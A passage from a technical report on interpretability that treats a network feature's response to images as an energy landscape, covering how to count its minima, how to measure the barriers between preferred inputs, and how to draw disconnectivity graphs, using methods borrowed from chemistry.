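Suppose 100 searches reach 13 different minima, with hit counts of 40, 22, 12, 8, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Four minima were reached once (f₁ = 4) and three were reached twice (f₂ = 3). The Good–Turing estimate is 4/100, so about 4 per cent of starts lie in basins that no search has reached. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of minima is 13 + 0.99 × 16/6, or about 15.6, which is two or three more than the searches found. According to *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, Chao1 gives a lower bound on the true number when the sample is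 large. The unreached 4 per cent could be divided among three basins or three thousand.

Both estimates are sensitive to duplicates. If two of the four minima hit once were shifted copies of the most common image, f₁ would fall to 2, the Good–Turing estimate to 2 per cent and the Chao1 total to 11.7. The estimates also apply only to the rule used to choose the starting points. If all the searches start from noise, neither estimate accounts for basins that can be reached only from photographs.

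Stopping rules of this kind can fail even on small problems. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) examines a crystal in which an extra atom has six stable positions. A Bayesian rule for searches from random starting points predicts the total number of minima from the number found, and ends the search when the two numbers are within 0.5 of each other. With six minima found, the rule stops after 92 searches, but a third of runs of that length would miss at least one of the six positions.

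Larger problems are harder to search exhaustively. Calef and colleagues ran searches for months on many processors, and for most problems with 120 to 180 points they were still finding new minima at a substantial rate. Using the Good–Turing estimate and an assumption about how quickly the rarer basins shrink, they predicted a total of at least tens of thousands of minima for close to 200 points. *Exploring the energy landscape of the Thomson problem* (2025) reports that later searches found far more minima than Calef and colleagues had observed or predicted.

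### A large basin can have a low peak

It is tempting to read hit counts as a ranking of preferred inputs, with the most frequent result as the feature's favourite. But a hit count estimates the share of starts in a basin, and that share can be unrelated to the height of the peak. Take a feature with two templates at right angles, w₁ of length 1 and w₃ of length 0.8. With the penalty included, the height of the landscape is

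−E(x) = max(w₁·x, w₃·x) − ½|x|²

The templates are the peaks, with heights of 0.5 and 0.32. The border between the basins is a flat surface through the origin, made up of the images that match both templates equally well. If x lies on one side, −x lies on the other, so any rule that draws x and −x equally often as starting points sends half of the searches to each peak. Shortening w₃ to 0.1 lowers its peak to 0.005, a hundredth of the other's height, but half of the searches still end there.

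Adding a threshold can make the higher peak the rarer one. Let w₁ now have length 2 and w₂ length 1, again at right angles, and let the first template count only by the amount its match exceeds 1:

−E(x) = max(w₁·x − 1, w₂·x) − ½|x|²

The peak at w₁ has a height of 1 and the peak at w₂ a height of 0.5. The threshold moves the border between their basins away from the origin, towards w₁. With random noise starts that have a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel, 1.3 per cent fall in the basin of the higher peak. At least one of five restarts would find that peak about 6 per cent of the time. In the other 94 per cent, all five would converge to the weaker image at w₂.

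Molecular landscapes are easier to search. In *Power-law distributions for the areas of the basins of attraction*, Massen and Doye studied three model materials of 256 atoms and found that deeper minima had much larger basins. Basin sizes followed an approximate power law over 13 to 18 powers of ten. Any feasible number of random starts would therefore miss many of the small basins, but these belong mostly to shallow minima, which matter less.

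This pattern depends on neighbouring points having similar energies. *Landscape statistics of the low autocorrelated binary string problem* compares several model landscapes and finds that the deepest valleys have the largest basins in all but one of them. The exception assigns each point a random energy, independent of its neighbours, and its low-energy minima have basins of nearly equal size. A trained network's response landscape is not random in this way, but whether its stronger peaks have larger basins has to be measured. A search report should therefore list each minimum's activation and hit count separately.

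### Basin-hopping

Random restarts discard everything a search has learned. Basin-hopping uses each minimum as the starting point for the next search, which helps when good minima lie near one another. Wales and Doye (1997), in *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, repeat the following steps:

1. Start at a minimum x with energy E.
2. Move every coordinate by a random amount.
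3. Descend from there to a minimum x′ with energy E′.
4. Accept x′ with probability min(1, exp(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE = E′ − E. Otherwise, go back to x.

The program always accepts a move to a lower minimum and sometimes accepts a move to a higher one, with T setting how often. In the earlier example, moving from the preferred input with an activation of 10 to the one with an activation of 8 gives ΔE = 2. The program accepts this move 37 per cent of the time at T = 2 and less than 2 per cent of the time at T = 0.5. The formula does not use the activation of 5 at the pass between them. In effect, the method replaces the energy at every point with the energy of the minimum below it. This turns the landscape into a set of flat steps, one for each basin, and the program can cross between neighbouring steps anywhere along their border.

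The inputs are a starting image, a hop size and a value for T, and the output is the sequence of minima visited, including the lowest. Wales and Doye made five runs of 5,000 hops from random starts for each cluster of up to 110 atoms, adjusting the hop size so that the program accepted half of the moves. For the 38-atom cluster, whose lowest minimum lies in the narrower of two funnels, four of the five runs found that minimum. For 75 atoms, only 4 of 100 runs found the lowest minimum, and the other 96 got stuck in a different type of structure.

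When basin-hopping fails, it has typically explored one funnel thoroughly and missed another. It still improves on random restarts. Pickard and Needs found the lowest minimum for 38 atoms fairly easily with random starts alone, but failed for 75, 98 and 150 atoms. When they added random displacements after each descent and kept only the improvements, they found it for all three sizes, although 75 and 98 atoms took lengthy runs. Starting from a related solution can help even more. Wales and Doye found the lowest minimum for 76 atoms only in short runs that began from the best structures for 75 and 77 atoms.

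Ballard and colleagues used basin-hopping on the training error of small neural networks. Using it on the response of a single feature in an image classifier has so far only been proposed, and would take a lot of computation. A run of 5,000 hops with 3,000 gradient steps per descent takes 15 million steps, a thousand times as many as Bladon and Bent used for each brain area. One can reduce this number by descending roughly during the run and refining only the best results afterwards, as Wales and Doye did.

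A small hop in the pixels may lead the search back to the same image, while a very large one amounts to a random restart. A moderate hop in a generator's code can change the content of the picture and keep it realistic. Activations have no common scale, so a temperature T that suits one feature may be useless for another. One could set T from the spread of activations among the minima that an initial multi-start search finds.

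Hit counts from basin-hopping do not estimate basin sizes directly, because the acceptance rule favours low energies. Massen and Doye corrected for this bias by dividing out the factor exp(−E/T).

### Starting from real images

If a feature responds to several kinds of photograph, one can start a search from each kind. Multifaceted feature visualization, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, was an early method of this type. For an output unit of CaffeNet, it starts from the roughly 1,300 training images of the unit's class and proceeds as follows:

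1. Run each image through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer.
2. Compress these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
3. Place the images on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and run activation maximization from each average.

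The method requires ten descents and one pass of the photographs through the network. The resulting images varied visibly. Those for "movie theater" included rows of seats indoors and a façade at night, and those for "bow tie" included ties on people and on cats. Some images for "grocery store" looked so much like a single kind of produce that the network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" as the top class.

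For each hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most. They saw no noticeably different facets in the first two layers, and increasingly varied ones from the third layer on. One unit in the sixth layer produced what looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. They picked these examples by hand to show diversity, so the examples do not show how often a unit has several facets.

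The method always returns ten images because the user sets the number of clusters in advance, and it doesn't test whether they are ten distinct minima. For some hidden units, starting points as different as a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog, which suggests that one basin can span several clusters. Two images within one cluster could also belong to different basins, and averaging them would hide this. Nguyen and colleagues left open the true number of facets.

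A simple extension would be to descend from every photograph instead of ten averages and count how many descents end in each basin. The counts would estimate the share of photographs in each basin, which is more relevant to how the network is used than the share of random noise. The search would still miss any preferred input that no photograph leads to.

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* sought variety by replacing the clusters with the reward for differences described earlier. The user chooses the number of images and the weight of the reward, and the computation required grows with the number of images. Because the reward changes the energy, the results may not be minima of the original landscape. To check, one can switch off the reward and continue descending from each image. Images that then converge to the same minimum were in the same basin. The diffusion-model samples of Zhou and colleagues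 show a feature's range of inputs but are not sorted into basins.

### Why the full list is out of reach

The number of minima usually grows exponentially with the size of a system. Frank Stillinger and Thomas Weber gave an informal argument for this in 1982, and Pickard and Needs present a short version. Divide a large system of N atoms into M equal parts. If the parts are big enough to settle almost independently, any stable arrangement of one part can occur with any stable arrangement of the others. The number of minima n(N) then satisfies

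n(N) = [n(N/M)]^M

which has the solution n(N) = exp(αN) for some constant α. Doubling the size of the system squares the number of minima.

In *Evolution of the Potential Energy Surface with Size for Lennard-Jones Clusters*, Doye, Miller and Wales obtained a nearly complete list of 1,467 minima for a cluster of 13 atoms. They considered a complete list impossible for the larger clusters they studied. For 147 atoms, Wales and Doye quoted an estimate of about 10⁶⁰ minima, but warned against taking it too seriously because a slightly different formula fitted to the same data gives 10²⁵⁹.

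The number of minima in a network's training error also grows with the size of the network. Ballard and colleagues found 162 minima for a network with three hidden units and 19,045 for one with six. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of minima.

The argument carries over to images when different regions affect the feature independently. The channel described earlier, with 16 separate patches and 2¹⁶ minima, is an exact example. A large number of pixels does not by itself produce many minima. For example, a feature that takes the better match of two templates has two peaks whether the image has a hundred pixels or a million. Real features probably fall between these cases, and nobody knows how fast their minima multiply as images get larger. But even if the number of minima doubled only once for every thousand pixel values, a feature in CaffeNet would have about 10⁴⁶ minima.

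Listing groups of minima is more practical than listing every minimum. Doye and colleagues put two minima in the same group if moving from each through ever lower neighbouring minima can lead to the same lowest one. All 1,467 minima of the 13-atom cluster fall into a single group. The 6,000 minima they collected for 55 atoms form 56 groups, and the 6,000 for 38 atoms form 116. For images, grouping could combine minima that differ only slightly in texture or position, leaving a list short enough for a person to inspect. However, this method requires knowing which minima are neighbours and how high the passes between them are. A possible substitute is Attraction-Diffusion, which Hill and colleagues use to test whether a noisy walk can get from one minimum to another.

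## Measuring the barriers between preferred inputs

Two searches may end at variants of one pattern, with only a small drop in activation between them, or at patterns separated by images that barely activate the feature. A list of preferred inputs does not distinguish these cases, so we also need the height of the lowest pass between the two inputs.

Any continuous path from input a to input b has a highest energy somewhere along it. The pass is the lowest value this maximum can take:

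E_pass(a, b) = min over all paths of (max of E along the path)

The barrier from a is E_pass − E(a). Nobody can check every path through a space of thousands of dimensions, so researchers construct one path at a time. The highest energy on any path is an upper bound on E_pass, because another path may have a lower maximum.

### The straight line is only a bound

The simplest path is the straight line, x(t) = (1 − t)a + tb, which fades one image into the other as t goes from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of a feature with two templates of equal length, this line happens to go through the pass, so it gives the exact barrier, but for other features its estimate can be badly wrong.

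Take a feature that responds to stripes of one width and orientation, wherever they fall. Let u be an image of such stripes and v the same stripes shifted by a quarter of their period, which makes the two images perpendicular. Both have length 1, and the activation is

f(x) = √((u·x)² + (v·x)²)

For any mixture of u and v, the feature's response equals the length r of the image. With the penalty at σ = 1, the height of the landscape is r − ½r², which peaks at 0.5 when r = 1. Both u and −u, the same image with black and white swapped, have r = 1, so they are equally good inputs. The barrier between them is zero, because sliding the stripes sideways by half a period turns u into −u while r stays at 1. Every image along this path is equally good, and together these inputs form part of a ring. Fading u directly into −u overestimates the barrier as 0.5, because that path passes through a uniform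 grey image with a height of 0.

### The nudged elastic band

The nudged elastic band starts with a chain of points, usually on the straight line, and bends it towards lower energy. Chemists call the points "images", and for a response landscape they really are images. The two ends stay fixed at the preferred inputs, and the program repeats these steps for every point xᵢ between them:

1. Estimate the direction of the chain, τ, as a vector of length 1 towards the neighbour with the higher energy.
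2. Compute the downhill force −∇E(xᵢ) and remove the part that lies along τ.
3. Add a spring force that acts only along τ and evens out the gaps between neighbours.
4. Move the point a small step along the total force.

With a spring stiffness of k, the total force is

Fᵢ = −∇E(xᵢ) + (∇E(xᵢ)·τ)τ + k(|xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ| − |xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁|)τ

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, explain why each force acts in only some directions. The full downhill force would make the points slide off the pass into the basins, leaving the most important stretch unsampled. If the full spring force acted, stiff springs would pull the chain straight, making it cut corners and miss the pass.

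The chain rarely has a point exactly at the pass. Goswami, Gunde and Jónsson (2026), in *Enhanced Climbing Image Nudged Elastic Band method with Hessian Eigenmode Alignment*, describe the standard remedy. The program frees the highest point from its springs and reverses the part of the force on it that lies along the chain. The point then climbs along the chain while descending in all other directions.

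The result depends on the starting path, so it is worth trying several. In the stripes example, the gradient everywhere on the line from u to −u points along the line. A band that starts on this line therefore has no sideways force on it, so it stays there and gives a barrier of 0.5. If the band starts with any slight bend, it moves outwards to the ring and the barrier falls to zero.

Draxler and colleagues also use paths between other pairs as a check. A path from a to b and a path from b to c together form a path from a to c, so the pass between a and c is no higher than the higher of the two known passes. For 13 preferred inputs, 12 paths that link them all give upper bounds on the pass height for all 78 pairs.

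A chain can also miss a ridge between two neighbouring points. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) applied the band to a network's 136 weights and found much larger losses between the points than at them. Draxler and colleagues check nine places in each gap and add points where the loss is too high. They used the method on the weights of image classifiers and found almost flat paths between separately trained networks. Each path took about as much computation as training the network once. A path between images takes less. With 30 points and 3,000 steps, it requires 90,000 gradient computations, as many as 30 of Bladon and Bent's searches.

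### Searching from one preferred input

Other methods start from one preferred input and look for a way out of its basin. They use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of E, which describes how the surface curves in each direction. The softest direction is the one with the lowest curvature. *Efficient Implementation of Gaussian Process Regression Accelerated Saddle Point Searches* (2025) gives the rule. While the curvature is positive in every direction, move uphill along the softest one. Once it is negative along the softest direction n, follow the downhill force F with its component along n reversed:

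F′ = F − 2(F·n)n

The search ends when the force vanishes, at a transition state. Chemists often find n with a dimer, a pair of points a small distance Δ apart, centred on the current position. The program rotates the pair until the curvature along its axis is as low as possible, estimating the curvature from the gradients at the two ends:

C ≈ (∇E(x + ½Δn) − ∇E(x − ½Δn))·n / Δ

This avoids computing the full Hessian, which would have about 24 billion entries for CaffeNet's 154,587 pixel values. Ballard and colleagues used both an elastic band and this kind of single-ended search on the training error of small networks. They found 1,504 transition states for a network with three hidden units and 34,052 for one with six.

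A single-ended search can reach a pass that is already known or leads somewhere irrelevant. Goswami and colleagues calculate that if the estimate of n is off by more than 45 degrees, reversing the force can push the search away from the pass. They therefore alternate between the two methods. The band brings its highest point close to the pass between the chosen minima, and short dimer searches refine that point as long as n stays roughly aligned with the chain.

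### Trouble with ReLUs and large images

A ReLU network with a penalty on the squared size of the image has the same upward curvature in every direction inside a linear piece, so a search there has no softest direction to follow and never encounters negative curvature.

A dimer that straddles the border between two pieces gives a negative curvature, but the value is an artefact that depends on Δ. For the feature with two perpendicular templates and σ = 1, the formula gives 1 − √2/Δ at the pass, which is about −13 for Δ = 0.1 and −140 for Δ = 0.01. The gradient also does not shrink to zero near the pass. Its length there is 0.71 on both sides of the border, so a search that ends only when the force vanishes would never stop.

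The elastic band works better because it needs only first derivatives. Its climbing point will move back and forth across the border, but with small steps it stays close enough to the pass to measure the height. For single-ended searches, one could replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, which would slightly change the landscape. Ballard and colleagues did not have this problem because their networks used a smooth activation function.

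Some other methods look for passes by minimizing the length of the gradient. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that on training losses these methods often end at points where the gradient is not zero but its length has stopped decreasing. This happens where the product of the Hessian and the gradient is close to zero. For a ReLU feature without a penalty, the Hessian is zero inside every linear piece, so this product is zero almost everywhere.

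Large images add further difficulties. They have so many directions that the softest may be a faint pattern of pixel changes that leads to an uninteresting basin. Elastic bands can stall where the surface is very flat, or so rough that the force changes sharply from one point to the next.

### Connecting photographs of the same class

The closest study on images used a simpler construction. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, worked mainly with GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their energy was the cross-entropy loss for a class, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the class. They chose pairs of photographs, A and C, with losses of about 0.0001 or lower, and proceeded as follows:

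1. Sample 1,000 points on the straight line from A to C and pick the one with the highest loss, B.
2. Lower the loss at B for 1,024 steps, moving only at right angles to the line, with penalties on large changes and on fine detail. Call the result B′.
3. Sample 500 points along the two straight segments from A to B′ and from B′ to C.
4. If the loss on a segment still rises above 0.001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9 per cent, repeat the procedure on that segment.

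In their examples with two photographs, a single bend was enough. B′ looked almost identical to B, and in the example they analysed, the largest pixel change was 1 to 5 per cent of the image's largest pixel value. They also connected photographs to adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that the network assigns them to the wrong class. Joining a photograph of a golf ball to an image of a revolver that the network classified as a golf ball took more than one round.

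To compare the two situations, Vrabel and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines for 5,000 pairs of each kind, five per class:

| Pairs | Highest loss, mean | Highest loss, median | Rise above the worse end, mean | Rise above the worse end, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two real photographs | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Real and adversarial | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

A loss of 2.27 corresponds to a class probability of about 10 per cent, and 5.82 to about 0.3 per cent. The rise in loss above the worse image in a pair is closer to what this report calls a barrier than the highest loss is. Subtracting the mean rise from the mean highest loss gives an average loss of 1.27 for the worse photograph in a real pair, so many of these photographs were far from the near-perfect examples used to build paths. The figures also cover only straight lines, so they show that adversarial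 images are harder to reach directly, but not that the lowest pass to them is higher.

The shape of the straight-line curve is still informative. Vrabel and colleagues used these curves and the class scores to train a detector of adversarial images for another network. It was 93.7 per cent accurate against one advanced attack but only 69.8 per cent against the simplest one.

One of their experiments is close to feature visualization. They optimized two images for the "golf ball" class, one that partly resembled a golf ball and one that contained only fine, noise-like patterns. A path with a single bend connected the two images, and the loss along it stayed far below 0.001. The images would look unrelated to a person, and a search program could have returned either one.

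They found a low-loss path in every case they tried, including in a vision transformer and in three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. A more heavily regularized vision transformer was a partial exception. Its lowest loss on a real photograph was around 0.05, so no photograph met the threshold, and paths between the lowest-loss photographs typically needed three or more segments.

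### The percolation conjecture

Low-loss paths also exist in a network that has learned nothing. Vrabel and colleagues took an untrained ResNet18 and optimized two inputs for the same class until their losses were below 0.0005. Two rounds of the procedure produced a path of four segments with a loss below 0.001 throughout. (On an untrained GoogLeNet, the optimization failed to find suitable inputs.)

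They suggest that this is a general effect of high-dimensional geometry, and base their argument on percolation theory, which studies how randomly filled cells of a grid join into clusters. On a flat grid, a cluster spans the whole grid once the probability of filling each cell exceeds about 0.59. With more dimensions, each cell has more neighbours and the critical probability falls roughly in inverse proportion. The argument runs as follows:

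1. A small change in the input changes the network's output only slightly. One can therefore cut the input space into cubes so small that the output within each cube stays inside an interval of width δ. The interval serves as the cube's label.
2. Two inputs with almost the same output lie in cubes that share a label. If a chain of neighbouring cubes with that label joins them, there is a path along which the output hardly changes.
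3. If each cube received the label independently with probability p, the chance that an input lies outside the one giant cluster would be about e^(−pd), where d is the number of dimensions.

With p = 0.001, this chance is about 5 per cent for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 10⁻⁶⁷ for an image the size of a CaffeNet input.

Vrabel and colleagues call this a conjecture and offer a proof sketch, because the independence assumed in step 3 is unrealistic. Neighbouring inputs give similar outputs even in an untrained network. They expect this similarity to make connections more likely, but have not proved it. The sketch also covers only networks with random weights, though they speculate that training favours functions that vary little between similar inputs.

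High dimension alone does not remove barriers. The feature with two perpendicular templates has a barrier of 0.25 however many pixels the image has. This barrier does depend on the penalty. Without the penalty, adding the second pattern before removing the first gives a path from w₁ through w₁ + w₂ to w₂ along which the activation stays at exactly 1. Vrabel and colleagues likewise judged their finished paths by the loss alone, without the penalties they had used to find B′.

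### Class loss can hide a barrier in activation

None of these experiments measured the activation of a hidden feature, and even for an output unit, loss and activation can give very different barriers. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and gives all but one of them a score of 0. If the remaining class has a score of f, its loss is

ln(1 + 999e^(−f))

This loss is below 0.001 whenever f is above 13.8. Two preferred inputs with scores of 30 and a pass at 15 between them would count as connected, since the loss at the pass is 0.0003. In terms of activation, however, the barrier is 15, half the height of the peaks. The network therefore remains confident along a low-loss path, but the unit's response may rise and fall a great deal.

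One could test hidden features by repeating the A, B, B′, C construction with the activation in place of the loss. The threshold would have to be relative, such as 90 per cent of the weaker peak. The construction requires inputs that can vary continuously, so it would have to be adapted for the discrete tokens of a language model.

### The objection from thin paths

If hidden features behave like classes, two preferred inputs that look unrelated would have almost no barrier between them, because a change too faint to see would be enough to route the path around any barrier. A disconnectivity graph drawn in pixel space would show one group of minima, even if the feature responded to several unrelated things.

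Work on classifiers gives this objection considerable support. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths between inputs along which CaffeNet's predicted class never changed. They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds (two photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example, and a photograph and altered random noise) and found a path for every pair.

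Keeping the same predicted class is a weak requirement, but some paths also keep the network's confidence high. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of a goose and moved step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the move that would change the network's confidence, then made a small correction to keep the confidence up. The final image looked like the terrier, but ResNet-50 still confidently classified it as a goose. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the goose to this image. The usual defence, training networks to resist adversarial examples, did not remove such paths.

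The size of the high-confidence regions helps explain why detours are so easy to find. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a CIFAR-10 photograph of one class and searched for an image of another class, moving only in a randomly chosen set of directions. Fewer than 72 of the 3,072 possible directions were typically enough to reach a 50 per cent probability for the new class. A program that can adjust every pixel of B has far more directions to move in.

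*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) reports a theorem that every class region is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, all the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and unbounded in both directions. The theorem does not apply to networks with ordinary ReLU activations because ReLU is flat below zero.

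Images of a class may be connected by more than isolated paths. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of one class into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface on which the predicted class stayed the same. If such a surface exists, one path between two images can be gradually shifted into another without leaving the class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. In untrained CIFAR-100 networks, whose scores they first adjusted so that more than one class appeared, they filled only 877 of 1,520 loops. The other attempts reached the limit of refinement, so it is unknown whether those loops can be filled.

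These tests have a resolution of about half a grey level per pixel. In a test region with a known hole, the method missed the hole when it was half that size or smaller. A path checked at 500 points can likewise cross a narrow barrier that lies between two of those points.

### Measuring barriers in a restricted or smoothed space

One reply to the objection is to allow only paths through images that a person would recognize as realistic. Hill and colleagues do this for networks that model images, by searching over the codes of a small generator. Their Attraction-Diffusion test pulls a noisy walk from one minimum towards another, x*, with the energy

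E(x)/T + α|x − x*|

The higher the barrier, the stronger the pull (the larger the α) needed to carry the walk over it. Applied to a feature, this method would measure a barrier among the images that the generator can produce.

Restricting paths to generated images can raise the pass, so part of this barrier may come from the generator, and another generator may give a different answer. The codes can also have thousands of dimensions, so thin paths may exist among them too. To check, one can repeat Vrabel and colleagues' procedure on the codes and see whether a tiny change to the code at B removes the barrier.

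The alternative is to smooth the landscape by averaging f over many noisy copies of each image. Suppose two preferred inputs have activations of 10, and a thin channel with an activation of 10 joins them through surroundings where the activation is 2. If the noise pushes 95 per cent of the copies of an image in the channel into the surroundings, the average activation for that image is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4. If the peaks are broad enough for their averages to stay near 10, smoothing raises the barrier from 0 to about 7.6.

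However, a preferred input as narrow as the channel would also drop to about 2.4 and could vanish from the list, so which peaks remain depends on the noise level the researcher chooses. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. With 50 noisy copies per point, the elastic band described above needs 4.5 million gradient computations for one pair.

Measuring both barriers for the same pair would be most informative. If a feature has peaks of 10, a pixel-space barrier of 0.1 and a generator barrier of 6, the two inputs are separate among the images the generator can produce, but someone could move between them by altering pixels freely, with hardly any loss of activation. The generator barrier is more relevant to interpreting the feature's response to photographs, and the pixel-space barrier to judging how easily someone could manipulate the feature. Repeating the generator measurement on a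 network with random weights would help show whether the larger barrier comes from training. If random features have barriers just as high relative to their peaks, the generator may be responsible.

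## Disconnectivity graphs and funnels

A single tree can record the pass heights between all pairs of preferred inputs. For 13 inputs, it needs only 13 leaves and at most 12 joins. Becker and Karplus (1997) introduced this tree, called the disconnectivity graph, in *The topology of multidimensional potential energy surfaces*, and used it to map the energy surface of a peptide just long enough to form one full turn of a helix.

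### Building the tree

The program needs a list of minima with their energies, and a list of passes with the energy of each pass and the two minima it connects. The searches described earlier supply both. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Put each minimum in a group of its own and draw a leaf at its energy.
2. Sort the passes from lowest to highest.
3. Take the lowest unused pass. If its two minima are already in the same group, ignore it.
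4. Otherwise, merge the two groups and join their branches at the energy of the pass.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until one group is left or the passes run out.

This has the same effect as slowly raising an energy threshold. At any threshold, two minima are in the same group if a path connects them without rising above that threshold. Chemists call such a group a superbasin. The pass height between two leaves is the height at which their branches meet. If the known passes run out before all the minima are joined, the tree stays in pieces because nobody has found a path between them.

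Becker and Karplus check the groups only at a series of chosen energies, so branches join at the first level above the pass. The spacing of these levels can greatly change the tree's shape. With a single very large interval, every minimum connects directly to the top of the tree. Very fine levels give every join exactly two branches, which makes the larger groupings hard to see.

### A tree for three templates

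Suppose a feature responds to whichever of three templates matches the image best. Templates w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and are 30° apart. Template w₃ is at right angles to both and has length 0.8. With the usual penalty, the height of the landscape is

−E(x) = max(w₁·x, w₂·x, w₃·x) − ½|x|²

The three templates are the minima of E, with energies of −0.5, −0.5 and −0.32. The pass between w₁ and w₂ is the one calculated earlier for templates 30° apart, at −0.4665. For two templates at right angles with lengths a and b, the height of the pass is a²b²/(2(a² + b²)). This puts the pass from w₃ to either of the others at −0.195. Raising the threshold gives these groups:

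| Threshold | Groups |
|---|---|
| −0.48 | {w₁}, {w₂} |
| −0.40 | {w₁, w₂} |
| −0.30 | {w₁, w₂}, {w₃} |
| −0.19 | {w₁, w₂, w₃} |

The tree has one branch for the two similar templates, with a shallow fork at its tip, and a second branch for w₃. The barrier from w₃ is 0.125, while the barrier from w₁ or w₂ to w₃ is 0.305. With levels 0.1 apart, starting at −0.5, the last join would appear at −0.1 and the barrier from w₃ would look like 0.22.

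We can also use the tree to remove near-duplicates. We choose a minimum barrier and delete every leaf that can reach another leaf at least as deep by climbing less than this barrier. A minimum barrier of 0.05 removes one of the two similar templates and keeps w₃.

### Merge trees and exact solutions

Topologists call the same structure a merge tree. The set of inputs whose energy is at or below a given threshold may consist of several separate pieces. As the threshold rises, a new piece appears at each minimum, and pieces join at the passes. The merge tree records the thresholds at which pieces appear and join. A disconnectivity graph built from a complete list of minima and passes, without rounding to levels, is the merge tree of E.

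For a feature without a penalty, each piece is a connected set of inputs that activate the feature by at least a given amount. Rescaling the activation changes the branch lengths but not the order in which the branches join, so the branching pattern is more dependable than the lengths.

In a small discrete space, a program can compute the whole tree exactly. Masuda, Islam and colleagues (2024) explain how to do this for brain recordings in *Energy landscape analysis based on the Ising model*. They reduce the activity of each of N brain networks to on or off, which gives 2ᴺ possible patterns, and fit an energy to how often each pattern occurs. Two patterns are neighbours if they differ in one network, and a minimum is a pattern with lower energy than all its neighbours. An efficient algorithm finds the lowest pass between any two minima. Following the steepest descent from each pattern also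 gives the exact size of every basin. With seven networks, they found five minima among the 128 patterns.

The same could be done for a feature that takes a small patch as input. If the patch is four by four pixels, each black or white, there are 65,536 possible images with 16 neighbours each. A program could run them all through the network and then check whether random restarts and elastic bands recover the exact tree. If the feature ends in a ReLU, many neighbouring images will have an activation of exactly zero, and the program should first combine these into one flat region. The search methods may have more difficulty with large photographs than with small patches.

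### Palm trees, willows and banyans

*Archetypal energy landscapes* (Wales, Miller and Walsh, 1998) compares the graphs of three very different clusters of atoms or molecules. *The energy landscape as a unifying theme in molecular science* (Wales, 2004) names three basic shapes after trees and treats a landscape with several funnels as a combination of palm trees. The last column below gives a proposed meaning for each shape when the landscape is that of a feature.

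| Shape | Appearance | Molecular example | Possible counterpart for a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm tree | One main stem with short branches along it | Cluster of 13 atoms | One pattern, with weaker variants that a search can easily leave |
| Willow tree | One main stem with long hanging branches | Cages of 60 carbon atoms | One strongest pattern, with weaker ones that trap a search |
| Banyan tree | Branches that fork into groups within groups | Cluster of 20 water molecules | Several facets, each with its own set of distinct versions |
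| Two palm trees | Two stems that join near the top | Cluster of 38 atoms | Two families of patterns with much weaker responses between them |

In a palm tree, the barriers on the way down are small, so a search from almost anywhere reaches the lowest minimum. In a willow, the barriers are higher, but a search with enough energy to cross them can still get there. A banyan slows the search because its barriers are large compared with the energy differences between neighbouring minima. Wales suggests that the water cluster gets its layered structure from the interplay between the positions and orientations of its molecules. A feature that depends on both the outline and the texture of an object might have a similar structure. Wales and colleagues caution that their three examples are not the only possible ones and may occur as parts of more complex landscapes.

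The finer branches can also carry information. For a cluster of 55 atoms, Doye and colleagues found eleven minima just above the lowest one. In each of them, one atom has left a corner and sits on the surface. The minima form four groups, one for each kind of face the atom can sit on, because the atom moves more easily within a face than between faces. If a feature's graph had a similar band of minima, the groups might be variants that differ in one detail.

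The tree does not show what the minima look like, which *Visualizing energy landscapes* (Smeeton, 2014) describes as a weakness of the method. For a feature, this is easy to fix by printing each minimum's image at the end of its branch.

### The double funnel of the 38-atom cluster

Doye and colleagues built their graph for the 38-atom cluster from 6,000 minima and 8,633 transition states, and drew branches for the 150 lowest minima. Energies are in units of ε, the energy needed to pull apart one pair of atoms. The lowest minimum, at −173.93ε, is a fragment of a regular crystal. The second lowest, at −173.25ε, is based on an icosahedron, a shape with 20 triangular faces. The lowest-energy path between them peaks at −169.71ε, so the barrier is 4.22ε from the crystal fragment and 3.54ε from the icosahedral structure.

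Just below the energy where the two stems join, the icosahedral funnel contains 446 of the minima in the sample and the crystal funnel only 47. The icosahedral structures also resemble the disordered, liquid-like arrangements from which a cooling cluster starts. Both facts help explain why most cooling runs enter the icosahedral funnel, even though the lowest minimum is in the crystal funnel. To change funnels, the cluster has to climb back into the disordered region.

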